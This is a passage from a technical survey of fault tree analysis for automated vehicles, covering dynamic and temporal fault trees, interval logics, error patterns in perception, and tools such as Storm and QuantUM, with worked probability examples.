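Engineers could check how often the lidar fails on approaches where the camera fails. If the camera fails once in 1,000 approaches, they can expect 59 camera failures in 59,000 approaches. If the lidar works in all 59, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 5% of camera failures, which puts the probability of both failing on the same approach below 0.00005. If the lidar also fails once in 1,000 approaches, independence would give a joint probability of one in a million. To support that figure, they would need about 3,000 camera failures without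 a lidar failure, which would take about three million approaches.

### Perception and planning failures at intersections

Combined failures can also involve components that do different jobs. Popov and colleagues modelled a vehicle whose perception system may overlook a hazard and whose driving policy may respond badly to it. Their "driving policy" includes the planner and the safety monitors that check it.

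The model has eight driving states, formed from three distinctions: faster or slower than 15 m/s, at an intersection or between intersections, and with or without a hazard that requires braking. The vehicle spends a random time in each state before moving to another. Accidents can happen only in the four states with a hazard. They count as serious in the fast states and minor in the slow ones.

When a hazard appears, the vehicle either detects it on time or fails to, in which case it usually detects it late. The driving policy can fail more often after a late detection than after a timely one. The model represents this dependence with a separate failure rate for each situation instead of multiplying two average rates.

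Popov and colleagues varied the failure rates in five sets of calculations and worked out the accident probability over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. These are the worst results from four of the sets:

| What can go wrong | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000; the policy is perfect after timely detection | 0.1% | 0.12% |
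| The policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵; perception is perfect | 1.2% | just over 2% |
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000; the policy fails at 10⁻⁵, or twice that after late detection; accidents can also happen before late detection | 1.8% | 3% |
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000; the policy fails only after late detection, at 10⁻³ | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |

The paper describes the second row as two orders of magnitude worse than the first, but the reported probabilities differ by a factor of only 12 to 17.

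The fifth set combined failures of both parts more systematically. Varying the probability of overlooking a hazard from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ had no noticeable effect, nor did varying the policy's failure rate after late detection from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The results fell into two groups according to the policy's failure rate after timely detection, which was either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. Popov and colleagues conclude that this rate dominates the vehicle's safety, and that simultaneous failures matter little with the values they chose.

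This depends heavily on those values. In a rough calculation with the highest rates in the fifth set, a double failure contributes about 0.0001 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for a policy failure after timely detection. The double failure can add only about 1%. If perception overlooked one hazard in 100, the two contributions would be equal. Popov and colleagues call overlook rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 very optimistic.

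The fifth set also excluded accidents that happen before the vehicle detects an overlooked hazard. In the third set, which included them, a tenfold reduction in the policy's failure rates lowered the probability of a serious accident only from 1.8% to 0.6%. This implies that nearly 0.5 percentage points came from a source that a better policy could not remove.

The movements between driving states come from recordings of human drivers, but the probability of overlooking a hazard, the policy's failure rates and the accident rates are assumptions. Popov and colleagues vary these assumptions to see which matter, so the results are better for setting design priorities than for predicting accident rates.

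The order of events matters in this model because the policy's higher failure rate applies only after perception has missed the hazard. An ordinary AND gate gives the same result whichever failure comes first, so a fault tree needs extra notation to express the order.

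## Notations for order and timing

The order in which parts fail can decide whether a vehicle is in danger. A car may have a main path (the computers and software that normally plan the drive), a simpler fallback path, and a switch between them. If the switch fails first and the main path fails a month later, the car cannot change to the fallback path. If the main path fails first, the switch moves the car to the fallback path, and a later failure of the switch is harmless.

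The braking pattern "19 or more of 150 steps" depends on the total duration of the errors, regardless of their order. Most notations that add time to a fault tree were designed to express order, and they handle duration poorly.

### The dynamic gates

Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), they wanted to combine the abilities of Markov models, which describe how a system moves between states, with the familiar look of a fault tree. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, applied the gates to fail-operational driving systems, which keep working safely for a set time after a component has failed. The examples in this table follow their designs:

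| Gate | Rule | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND | fails if all its inputs fail from left to right | the switch fails, then the main path |
| Sequence enforcer | lets its inputs fail only from left to right | a correctable memory fault counts only after the error correction has failed |
| Spare | activates the next part when the current one fails, and fails when no part is left | the fallback path takes over from the main path |
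| Functional dependency | makes its dependent events fail when its trigger fails | perception and planning both stop when the computer they share fails |

If the inputs of a priority-AND gate fail in the wrong order, the gate can no longer fail. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) calls such a gate "fail-safe". The term applies only to the diagram, since the vehicle may still be unsafe for other reasons.

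A sequence enforcer rules out certain orders of events everywhere in the model. It has no output, so an analyst uses it together with another gate, such as an AND. The guideline volume of ISO 26262 includes the same restriction and marks it with a boxed letter L.

Spare gates come in three kinds. A part in cold standby cannot fail before the gate activates it, a part in warm standby fails at a reduced rate until then, and a part in hot standby runs all the time and fails at its full rate. If the main path and the fallback path each have a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour when active, the probability that both fail within 10,000 hours is 0.0091 with a hot fallback, 0.0051 with a warm one that fails at a tenth of its full rate in standby, and 0.0047 with a cold one.

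A functional dependency passes a failure from one part of the tree to another. Ghadhab and colleagues use it to connect software blocks, so that a faulty output from one block becomes a faulty input to the next. This works even for blocks connected in a loop, which an ordinary tree cannot represent. The dependency shows that a failure spreads around the loop, but not how a value such as estimated speed changes on each pass. Junges and colleagues describe a probabilistic version, in which the trigger causes the dependent failure with a given probability, such as 0.8.

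### The probability of failing in order

*Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (Elderhalli, Ahmad and colleagues, 2018) defines every gate by its failure time. An AND gate fails when its last input fails, and an OR gate fails when its first input fails. A priority-AND gate with inputs X and Y fails when Y fails, if X failed no later than Y. Otherwise its failure time is infinite.

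This definition leads directly to a formula. Let X fail at a constant rate a and Y at a constant rate b, independently of each other. The probability that Y fails in a short interval du around time u is b·e^(−bu) du. The probability that X has already failed by then is 1 − e^(−au). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times until t gives

P(X fails before Y, and Y by time t) = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − e^(−au)) · b·e^(−bu) du

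= (1 − e^(−bt)) − b/(a + b) · (1 − e^(−(a+b)t))

The first term is the probability that Y fails, and the second removes the cases in which Y fails before X. If the switch and the main path both have a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, the result over 10,000 hours is 0.0045. An AND gate gives 0.0091, exactly twice as much before rounding, because two parts with equal rates are equally likely to fail in either order.

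When the failure rates differ, the less reliable part tends to fail first. If the main path fails ten times as often as the switch, the AND gate gives 0.060 and the priority-AND gate 0.026. If the rates are swapped, the AND value stays the same but the priority-AND value rises to 0.035. An engineer who used the AND gate to allocate a limited budget would therefore underestimate the benefit of improving the switch.

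Elderhalli and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify a more general form of this integral. It works for any continuous distribution of failure times, so it covers parts that wear out. In the version with constant rates, a ten-year-old switch that still works is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

### Converting the tree to a Markov chain

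The formula handles one gate. For a whole tree, analysts usually convert the diagram to a continuous-time Markov chain, which lists the possible states of the system and the rates at which it moves between them. For the car with a switch and a cold fallback path, the chain has only five states:

```
All working
├─ switch fails    → Switch failed
│                    └─ main path fails → No path left (a)
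└─ main path fails → Fallback driving
                     └─ fallback fails  → No path left (b)
```

The switch has no role once the fallback is driving, so the chain leaves out its later failure. If all three parts have the same rate λ, the system leaves the first state at a rate of 2λ and the middle states at a rate of λ. The probability that it has no path left by time t is then

1 − 2e^(−λt) + e^(−2λt)

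With the same rate and period as before, this probability is 0.0091, and each branch contributes half. An ordinary tree would join the switch and the main path with one AND gate, the main path and the fallback with another, and both gates with an OR. That tree gives 0.0173, nearly twice as much, because it counts switch failures that come too late to matter and allows the fallback to fail while it is turned off.

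Larger trees can produce Markov chains with millions of states. Ten basic events have 1,024 combinations of failed and working parts, but 9.9 million sequences of failures if the order always matters. Order usually matters at only a few gates, so a converter can merge many of these states. The standard conversion also requires constant failure rates.

### What the gates leave unsettled

The rule for a priority-AND gate does not specify what happens if both inputs fail at the same moment. Elderhalli and colleagues point out that two independent parts with continuous distributions never fail simultaneously. But a shared cause can make both inputs fail at once. Suppose the switch and the main path depend on one power supply, which fails at a rate of 0.000001 per hour, a tenth of their own failure rate. When the supply fails, the car loses both the switch and the main path at the same moment.

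An inclusive priority-AND gate counts a tie, in which its inputs fail at the same time, as a failure, and an exclusive one does not. Over 10,000 hours, the inclusive gate gives a failure probability of 0.0140 and the exclusive gate gives 0.0049. Only the inclusive gate is right for this car, because after a tie the car can neither use its main path nor switch to its fallback. An engineer who uses a software library's gate without checking its type could underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly three.

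Even an inclusive gate can give the wrong result if the software processes a dependency too late. Suppose a short circuit in the main computer also destroys the switch. If the software applies this dependency before updating the gate, both inputs fail together and the gate fails. If it updates the gate first, the gate registers a failed main path and a working switch and becomes fail-safe, so the switch's failure a moment later has no effect.

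Junges and colleagues compared four published meanings of dynamic fault trees with a new one of their own, the newer Petri net version in the table below. They translated each gate into a small Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places when events occur. The net stayed the same for all five meanings, and only the priorities of the events and the handling of ties changed:

| Version | Order in which failures move up the tree | When dependencies act | How ties between events are resolved |
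|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain version (Galileo) | inputs before gates | before other gates | at random |
| Interactive Markov chains (DFTCalc) | any order | mixed with other gates | left open |
| Markov automata (Storm) | inputs before gates | after other gates | left open |
| Older Petri net version | any order | mixed with other gates | at random |
| Newer Petri net version | inputs before gates | before other gates | left open |

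The last column matters when parts need the same spare at the same time. For example, perception and planning may each have their own computer and share a spare one. If a fault disables both of their computers, the analyst has to decide which function gets the spare. Choosing at random gives one probability for the whole tree, while leaving the choice open gives a best and a worst case. The range is more useful if the manufacturer has not yet decided which function gets the spare.

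#### A safety mechanism that fails first

A memory chip with error correction can tolerate most memory faults until the correction itself fails. Ghadhab and colleagues model this with a sequence enforcer rather than a priority-AND gate. If a priority-AND gate had the correction's failure as its first input and the memory fault as its second, the first fault that the chip corrected would make the gate fail-safe. Every later fault would then have no effect in the model, even if it occurred after the correction had stopped working.

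An example with invented rates shows how much this matters. Let the correction fail at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, and let correctable memory faults occur once every 1,000 hours on average. The table gives the probability of an uncorrected fault within 10,000 hours:

| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AND gate | 0.095 |
| Priority-AND gate | 0.010 |
| AND gate with a sequence enforcer | 0.086 |

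The last value is correct if memory faults keep occurring at random. The priority-AND gate was meant to be more precise, but it underestimates the risk almost ninefold and is much less accurate than the ordinary AND gate. It suits the switch and the main path because the main path fails only once. Ghadhab and colleagues note that a priority-AND gate may be better for other kinds of analysis.

### Errors that come and go

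Most of these trees assume that a failed part stays failed, but memory faults can recur. In Junges and colleagues' Petri nets, a token that marks a failure never leaves its place, and each event can fire only once. This assumption is reasonable for a broken circuit during a trip, but an object detector can miss a car in one frame, find it in the next and miss it again a second later.

Ghadhab and colleagues include transient faults, from which the hardware recovers, but assume that no other fault occurs during one. Their software adds a transient fault to the Markov chain only if the fault leads directly to the top event. Otherwise, the system returns to its previous state. This simplification leaves out little risk for brief hardware faults, but it would be useless for missed detections. One missed frame is harmless, so the model would discard each miss and never reach a state with two misses.

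Other researchers have added repair to dynamic fault trees, which would let a detector recover. This raises new questions about order. Suppose a priority-AND gate requires the lidar to fail before the camera, but the camera misses the car first and recovers, then the lidar misses it, and then the camera misses it again. Under one reading, the gate is permanently fail-safe after the camera's first miss, while under another, the camera's second miss starts a new sequence. Both readings leave open how long the two sensors have to be wrong at the same time.

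### Temporal fault trees

Some researchers have added time to the logic of the tree instead of converting the tree to a chain of states. Palshikar's temporal fault trees of 2002 use gates based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when something is true. Such a gate can refer to the past, for example by requiring that its input was true in each of the last n time steps. A priority-AND gate cannot express this condition on duration. It gives the same result whether the switch fails a second or a year before the main path.

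Schilling's *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) focuses on the order of events. It is the English version of a 2009 thesis that Schilling wrote while working in BMW's functional safety team. Schilling found that ordinary fault trees gave overly pessimistic results for modern vehicle electronics, which could lead engineers to choose unnecessarily expensive designs. Markov chains offered a solution but lacked many of the conveniences of fault trees, including minimal cut sets.

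Schilling added two operators to ordinary Boolean logic, one for "A before B" and one for "A and B at the same time". If A and B both occur, either A came first, B came first, or they occurred together. These three cases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to the probability of A AND B. With such rules, an analyst can reduce a tree to its minimal cutset sequences, the smallest combinations of events and orders that cause the top event.

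For the car with a switch, if the fallback runs in hot standby, there are two such combinations:

- the switch fails before the main path
- the main path and the fallback fail, in either order

Their probabilities are 0.0045 and 0.0091. Adding them and subtracting the overlap, 0.0045 × 0.0952, gives 0.0132, compared with 0.0173 for the ordinary tree. An analyst can do this calculation by hand and see which combination contributes more. For larger trees, where the exact calculation is laborious, Schilling describes two approximations.

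### Following the vehicle through time

The order and duration of failures don't capture the vehicle's speed or its distance from an obstacle. *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018) includes both by dividing the vehicle's possible states into small cells. Each cell specifies a range of speeds, positions and headings, as well as the condition of the brakes. In the paper's example, the brakes deliver all, half or a quarter of the braking that the controller requests.

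A simulator starts from sample points in each cell and calculates where the vehicle will be one time step later. If eight of ten points end up in a given cell, the probability of moving there is 0.8. The method multiplies this by the probability that the brakes change condition during the step. It then works back one step at a time from the top event, a collision with a stationary vehicle, and drops every path whose probability falls below a chosen limit.

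This backward search resembles that of a fault tree, but each step covers a fixed length of time, so the result includes timing. The drawback is the number of cells. The case study uses six variables for the vehicle's motion, and dividing each into only ten ranges would give a million combinations, or three million with the three brake conditions.

The method also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. To include missed detections, an analyst would have to add the number of misses so far as another variable. Counting from 0 to 19 would multiply the number of cells by 20. Dropping improbable paths is also risky, because the probabilities of many unlikely paths to a collision can add up to a large one.

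### Trees whose events are formulas

Czarnecki and Kuwajima put the timing inside the events, so a node of their tree contains a whole error pattern. They state that earlier extensions, such as dynamic and temporal fault trees, added temporal gates but did not use temporal specifications as nodes.

This is true of the gates described above, but older research contradicts the general claim. In *From Safety Analysis to Software Requirements*, Hansen, Ravn and Stavridou (1998) interpreted fault trees as formulas in a real-time interval logic, which is used to describe periods of time. They wanted to derive software safety requirements from the results of a fault tree analysis, using the same system model for both.

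Ravn had helped to develop such a logic, the Duration Calculus, in 1991. Hansen and Zhou, in *Duration Calculus*, describe its basic idea. Time is a real number, and each state of the system is a function that is true or false at every moment. The calculus can then refer to the total time for which a state is true. Its standard example is a gas burner that may leak for at most a twentieth of any period of a minute or longer:

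ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20 ∫Leak ≤ ℓ

Here ℓ is the length of the period in seconds, and ∫Leak is the total time that gas leaks. This condition has much the same form as the braking pattern. A short leak is harmless, but several can add up to a dangerous one, and their order does not matter.

A formula of this kind can also require two errors to overlap, which an AND gate over two error patterns cannot do. If C means that the camera misses the car and L means that the lidar misses it, ∫(C and L) ≥ 1.9 requires both sensors to miss the car at the same time for a total of at least 1.9 seconds.

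Schäfer later linked fault trees to model checking, in which software searches every possible behaviour of a model for violations of a formula, in *Combining Real-Time Model-Checking and Fault Tree Analysis* (2003). The idea of using temporal statements as the events in a fault tree was at least 25 years old when MoSAFE appeared.

MoSAFE differs more clearly in how engineers obtain the patterns, by working backwards through models of the components, and in how they use them to set requirements. Conventional software can meet a requirement never to show a certain behaviour, but no one can prove that an object detector will never show it, so the detector's requirement needs to include a probability.

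Czarnecki and Kuwajima wrote MoSAFE's conditions, such as "the vehicle never touches the car", in ordinary mathematical notation because it was simpler. They note that they could have used Signal Temporal Logic, a language for conditions on measured signals over time, so the logic is not essential to MoSAFE.

### The same condition in each notation

The differences are easiest to see in an example where the condition is that the detector misses a stopped car in at least 19 of 150 frames. An ordinary fault tree can express this with a 19-of-150 voting gate and one basic event per frame. The gate is easy to draw but has about 5.5 × 10²³ minimal cut sets, one for each way to choose 19 frames. Software could not list them all in any practical time, although calculating the probability takes a fraction of a second.

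The condition "19 misses in a row" needs a different tree. A run of 19 frames can start at any frame from 1 to 132, so the tree has an OR gate over 132 windows and an AND gate with 19 inputs for each window:

```
19 misses in a row
└─ OR
   ├─ AND: misses in frames 1 to 19
   ├─ AND: misses in frames 2 to 20
   ├─ …
   └─ AND: misses in frames 132 to 150
```

Because the windows overlap, each frame's event appears in up to 19 of them, so the AND gates are not independent.

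Dynamic gates add nothing here because the frames always occur in the same order, so a priority-AND gate over them gives the same result as an AND gate. The operators for order in Schilling's logic are redundant for the same reason. Palshikar's approach suits the run of misses, since a single gate can require that the detector has missed the car in each of the last 19 steps. The total number of misses is harder to express because basic temporal logic has no operator for counting. A formula has to state that there was a miss, another miss before it, and so on for 19 levels.

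In the Duration Calculus, with ten frames a second, both conditions are short:

| Condition, within a 15-second approach | Formula |
|---|---|
| Misses totalling at least 1.9 s | ∫Miss ≥ 1.9 |
| An unbroken miss of at least 1.9 s | some part of the approach has ℓ ≥ 1.9 and ∫Miss = ℓ |

MoSAFE uses ρ for the set of frames with a miss and writes the condition of at least 19 misses in total as |ρ| ≥ 19. It has a separate pattern for consecutive misses.

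None of these expressions contains a probability. An analyst who calculates one from the ordinary tree can easily get it wrong, because both the voting gate and the tree of windows treat frames as independent unless the analyst models the dependence between them. With a 10% miss rate and independent frames, the probability of 19 consecutive misses somewhere in the approach is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the misses follow a Markov chain with the same 10% rate and an average run of ten missed frames, the probability is about 0.2.

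The probabilistic dependency gate could represent this clustering in the tree. An analyst would connect each frame to the next, so that a miss in one frame causes a miss in the next with a probability of about 0.9. This takes 149 dependencies for one detector and one approach. A Markov chain can model the same clustering with 20 states, using two variables: the current run of misses and whether a run has already reached 19. The analyst can then use its result as the probability of one MoSAFE node, which keeps the tree small enough to read.

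The table compares the notations for this kind of work:

| Notation | What it expresses | What it assumes | What an analyst can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, one event per frame | the number of misses, or misses in a row | independent frames, unless the analyst adds dependencies | the probability for one approach |
| Dynamic fault tree | order, standby parts and dependent failures | permanent failures, and constant rates for the usual Markov chain | the probability of failure over time and the mean time to failure |
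| Schilling's temporal analysis | order and simultaneous events | known probabilities and rates for the basic events | minimal cutset sequences and their probabilities |
| Palshikar's temporal fault tree | conditions on earlier time steps | time divided into steps | which timed combinations of events cause the top event |
| Cell method of Hejase and colleagues | speed, position and hardware condition over time | a next state that depends only on the present one | the most probable paths to a collision |
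| Tree of interval-logic formulas | total time, unbroken time and overlap | a model of how the system's states change | software requirements, but no probability without a random model of the errors |
| MoSAFE | the size and timing of errors at each component | accurate models of the conventional software, for one scenario at a time | limits on error patterns, and their probability once tests supply error rates |

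## Software that builds and analyses the trees

A dynamic fault tree for a complete driving system can have hundreds of elements, and moving one function to another computer changes many of the links between them. Two research groups, one working with BMW and the other at the University of Konstanz, therefore wrote software that generates such trees from a vehicle's design. Both studies appeared before 2020 and deal mostly with hardware faults. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, whose trees contain error patterns, still derived them by hand.

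### From block diagrams to fault trees

Ghadhab and colleagues began with a diagram of three blocks: perception, planning, and a block that passes the planned path to the brakes, steering and motor. They compared three ways of keeping such a system working after a failure:

- Three equal paths each plan the drive, and a voter discards a single wrong result.
- A nominal path plans the full drive, including comfort functions, while a simpler safety path runs beside it. A checker switches to the safety path if the nominal plan fails or leaves the safe range.
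- A main path detects its own hardware faults and reports them to a switch, which then starts a fallback path.

The tree for each design has three layers. The system layer shows which blocks have to fail before the vehicle follows an unsafe path. For the second design, it looks like this:

```
Vehicle follows an unsafe path
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Nominal path fails
   │  └─ Safety path fails
   ├─ Checker fails
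   └─ Actuator management fails
```

In the block layer, a block can fail because of a failed computer, an internal fault or a wrong input. The hardware layer breaks down the failures of the computers and data buses.

Engineers write the first two layers by hand, and hardware manufacturers typically supply the third. The software then connects the layers by linking each bus to the inputs it carries and each computer to the blocks that run on it, so that a failed computer stops all its blocks. This takes milliseconds, so an engineer can assign a block to a different computer and compare the results straight away.

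#### Eight designs compared

The researchers analysed the trees with Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, which converts each tree into a Markov chain and calculates the probability of failure. The probabilities in this table are for 10,000 hours of operation:

| Scenario | Design | Elements in the tree | States in the chain | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | three voting paths, three driving computers | 233 | 5,377 | 1.6% |
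| II | nominal and safety path, three driving computers | 211 | 5,953 | 1.0% |
| III | nominal and safety path, two driving computers, one with extra error checking | 168 | 1,153 | 1.2% |
| IV | main and fallback path, two driving computers | 170 | 385 | 1.0% |
| V | nominal and safety path, one driving computer | 185 | 193 | 6.0% |
| VI | as II, without a separate control unit for the checker | 199 | 1,201 | 1.1% |
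| VII | nominal and safety path, five driving computers, two buses | 266 | 109,369 | 1.7% |
| VIII | nominal and safety path, eight driving computers, two buses | 305 | 5,179,105 | 1.7% |

These probabilities correspond to 1 to 6 failures per million hours, 100 to 600 times the ASIL D limit. The failure rates behind them are illustrative, so the probabilities don't measure the reliability of BMW's cars. In the model, each sensor, actuator and ordinary control unit fails once in 10 million hours. A standard driving computer has a permanent fault once in 100,000 hours and a transient one once in 10,000 hours, and its safety mechanism covers 60% to 99% of these faults.

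The comparison between designs is more useful. Scenario V fails six times as often as scenario II because both paths in scenario V depend on the same computer. The extra error checking in scenario III helps little because it also puts more load on the hardware, which the study represents by multiplying the failure rate by ten.

In scenarios II to IV, nearly all failures happen without the vehicle first falling back to reduced operation, so most of them probably come from parts without a backup. For example, all four actuators have to work, and at the assumed rate they would fail 40 times as often as ASIL D allows. Scenarios VII and VIII need seven working actuators, which would also explain why they do worse than scenario II despite having more computers. Adding another planning computer to these designs would be a poor use of money.

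Scenarios II and IV have almost the same failure probability but differ in what a customer would notice. After 10,000 hours, the probability that the vehicle has failed or lost some of its functions is 5.2% in scenario II and 1.6% in scenario IV. An ordinary fault tree could not provide most of these measures of reduced operation.

#### Calculating with part of the chain

The largest tree has 114 basic events, which allow about 2 × 10³⁴ combinations of failed and working parts. Storm reduces these to 5.2 million states, partly by using symmetry, which *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) also describes. If eight sensors are interchangeable, for instance, the chain only has to record how many have failed, which takes nine states instead of 256.

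Building the full chain for scenario VIII took 34 minutes on an ordinary computer, and calculating the failure probability took another 83 seconds. Storm can also build only the most relevant part of the chain and calculate upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. The upper bound is the probability if the system fails as soon as it leaves the built part, and the lower bound is the probability if it never fails after leaving. If the bounds are too far apart, Storm adds more states. With a permitted error of 1%, scenario VIII needed 206,410 states, or 4% of the total, and took 12 seconds.

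These bounds are certain to contain the exact result for the tree, unlike bounds estimated from a random sample. They do not account for mistakes in the tree or in its failure rates.

#### The missing perception errors

Each block's tree can include an internal fault, but Ghadhab and colleagues assumed the blocks have none. The perception block therefore fails only if its computer, its sensors or its data connection fails. The results exclude failures such as an object detector missing a pedestrian while all the hardware is working.

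An engineer could fill the gap with the rate of an error pattern. At two approaches an hour, the earlier limit of one pattern in 20 million approaches equals a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as for one actuator. But the chain would treat the affected path as permanently lost. If the nominal path had a two-second error in March and the safety path had one in April, both would count as failed in the tree. The tree would also treat errors in the two paths as independent, although the same fog may cause both.

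### Finding the causes in a design model

The BMW study, *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (Kölbl and Leue, 2018), used software called QuantUM to find which combinations of failed computers and functions are dangerous. The engineer draws each computer and function in SysML, a graphical language for system design, and specifies how it works, fails and recovers. QuantUM explores every state that they can reach together. For each route to a dangerous state, it keeps the shortest sequence of events that still leads there.

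The program then draws a fault tree with one OR gate at the top and an ordered AND gate for each sequence. A cause can also include the absence of an event. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes an earlier program that also generated fault trees from models and used priority-AND gates to show the order of events.

#### Moving one function

The Konstanz study compared two variants of a driving system with a primary computer and a backup computer. Each computer has its own perception and planning functions. A selection function normally uses the primary computer's plan and switches to the backup computer's plan after a failure. In variant 1 the selection function runs on a third, highly reliable computer, and in variant 2 it runs on the backup computer.

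This one change raised the probability of losing the driving commands during an hour's drive from 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 330. Two branches account for nearly all of the higher figure:

```
Vehicle receives no valid driving commands (variant 2)
└─ OR
   ├─ Undetected fault in the backup computer: 1.0 × 10⁻⁶
   ├─ Selection function outputs wrong data: 3.3 × 10⁻⁶
   └─ 14 other branches: about 10⁻⁸ together
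```

The values follow from the assumed rates. The backup computer has a fault with probability 10⁻⁴ in an hour, and 1% of its faults go undetected, so the first branch has a probability of 10⁻⁶. In variant 1, an undetected fault is dangerous only if the primary path also fails. One branch that combines it with a perception failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. In variant 2, the same fault stops the selection function, so the vehicle cannot use its healthy primary path.

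The computer detects the other 99% of faults and passes them as errors, in equal shares, to its three functions. Each function fails to handle 10% of its errors. The selection function therefore outputs wrong data with probability 10⁻⁴ × 0.99 × 1/3 × 0.1, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. Kölbl and Leue use the undetected fault to illustrate the difference between the variants, but the branch for detected faults contributes more than three times as much.

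#### Why better detection was not enough

Kölbl and Leue then raised the detection rate of the backup computer from 99% to 99.99%. The first branch fell to 10⁻⁸, but they saw no significant improvement overall, because a detected fault still sends an error to a function that may not handle it. Given the rates above, the total would fall by only about a fifth.

They next improved error handling in the selection function from 90% to 99%, and the total dropped to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. This step appears to contain a mistake. The share of unhandled errors falls from 10% to 1%, so the branch should shrink tenfold, but its published value shrinks a hundredfold, which fits a handling rate of 99.9%. At 99%, the total would be about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, still a large improvement but more than six times the published total.

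The low failure probability for variant 1 depends on the assumption that the two perception functions fail independently. Kölbl and Leue include software failures in these functions, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both functions fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, which a rough calculation suggests is about three quarters of variant 1's failure probability. If 5% of failures in the primary perception function also affected the backup, the joint probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁶. Variant 2 would then be less than twice as likely to fail as variant 1, instead of 330 times as likely.

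These perception failures also last far longer than missed detections. At the assumed repair rate of 0.04 per hour, a failed function takes an average of 25 hours to recover. Kölbl and Leue state that they do not address the behaviour of neural networks.

QuantUM's search for variant 1 took 64 minutes and covered 235,765 states. Storm built a Markov chain 22 times as large in about half the time, but engineers had already written the upper layers of the tree it started from. QuantUM automated more of the engineers' work and needed much more computing for each state.

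### Tools and file formats since then

*BDDs Strike Back* (2022) added binary decision diagrams to Storm after the BMW study. These diagrams branch on whether each basic event occurs, one event at a time, and merge branches that lead to the same result. Storm can now use Markov chains for only the parts of a tree that contain dynamic gates. It replaces each of these parts with a single basic event of the same probability, then analyses the rest of the tree with a decision diagram.

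*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents the current Storm program. Engineers can control it from Python, and some of its models accept a range where an exact probability is unknown. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) used Storm for a related calculation, in which each basic event's probability had a most plausible value and could be up to 20% higher or lower. The calculation generally took less than three seconds per tree on 125 random trees with an average of 239 nodes. Engineers can therefore check quickly whether a decision depends on a poorly known rate.

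The developers released SAFEST, a web-based editor for people who prefer to draw fault trees, which uses Storm for its calculations (Storm website, 2023). According to PrimaVera's product assessment, *Performance, cost, and risk*, SAFEST cannot import or export the file formats common in other tools, and users have tested it in only a few case studies.

The most widespread text format for dynamic fault trees is Galileo, named after an older program. Storm's documentation gives it as the input format for these trees. A main driving path with a cold fallback takes four lines:

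```
toplevel "NoPath";
"NoPath" wsp "MainPath" "FallbackPath";
"MainPath" lambda=0.00001 dorm=0.0;
"FallbackPath" lambda=0.00001 dorm=0.0;
```

Here "wsp" is a spare gate, "lambda" is the failure rate per hour, and "dorm" is the fraction of that rate that applies in standby. Galileo has no notation for repairs and supports only a few failure distributions, so *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) extended it with new keywords. Other formats include OpenPSA for ordinary trees and JANI for probabilistic models in general.

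Two programs can calculate different failure probabilities for the same tree. In a talk, Katoen (2023), one of Storm's developers, showed a tree with two basic events, with rates of 0.1 and 0.5, for which the program DFTCalc calculates a failure probability of 0.0175 and Storm calculates 0.3935. The lower result matches the probability that the slower event occurs first and the faster one second, while the higher result matches the probability that the faster event occurs at all. The programs interpret the gates differently, and a file that contains only the gates and rates does not show which interpretation the engineer intended.

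Commercial tools focus on linking fault trees to the design. According to Ansys' *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, the manual for its program medini analyze, the software builds a tree semi-automatically from a design model, carries over the components' FIT rates and updates the tree when the model changes.

### What trees with error patterns would need

Existing software could calculate the probability of a MoSAFE tree once its patterns and their probabilities are known. Deriving the patterns is harder, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima list several kinds of software that would help.

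#### Deriving the preconditions

One option is to adapt theorem provers, which already help to prove programs correct. A prover for driving software must handle both program logic and continuous motion. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest building on differential Floyd–Hoare logic, which extends the pre- and postconditions of ordinary programs to motion described by differential equations.

Simple components need less than that. The tracker in their example bridges nine missed frames. A program that searches for dangerous sequences only has to store the current run of misses, the total detector misses and the total tracker misses. The run has 11 possible values, and each total has 20 if counting stops at 19. This gives 4,400 combinations per frame, compared with 5.2 million states in the BMW study. The search would confirm that 19 tracker misses require at least 19 detector misses.

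It would also expose cases that are easy to overlook by hand. For example, a tracker that waits for three detections in a row turns a few missed detections into a long gap. A real tracker also estimates positions and speeds, which are continuous, so engineers would have to divide them into ranges or use a prover.

#### Learning patterns from simulation

If a component is too complicated for a proof, engineers can run it in simulation and use software to look for a rule that separates dangerous error sequences from harmless ones. This is called specification mining. The software starts with a template, such as "at least k misses in n frames", and chooses the values of k and n that fit the simulation runs.

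A mined rule holds only for the sequences in the runs it was mined from. From the simulated drives with the WISE-ADS driving system, a mining program would have set the limit at 24 missed frames, and the rule would not have covered a rare collision at 23. Engineers can reduce this risk by searching for a collision that violates the new rule, adding it to the data and repeating the process. A search that finds no such collision does not prove that the rule is complete.

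#### Choosing the approximation

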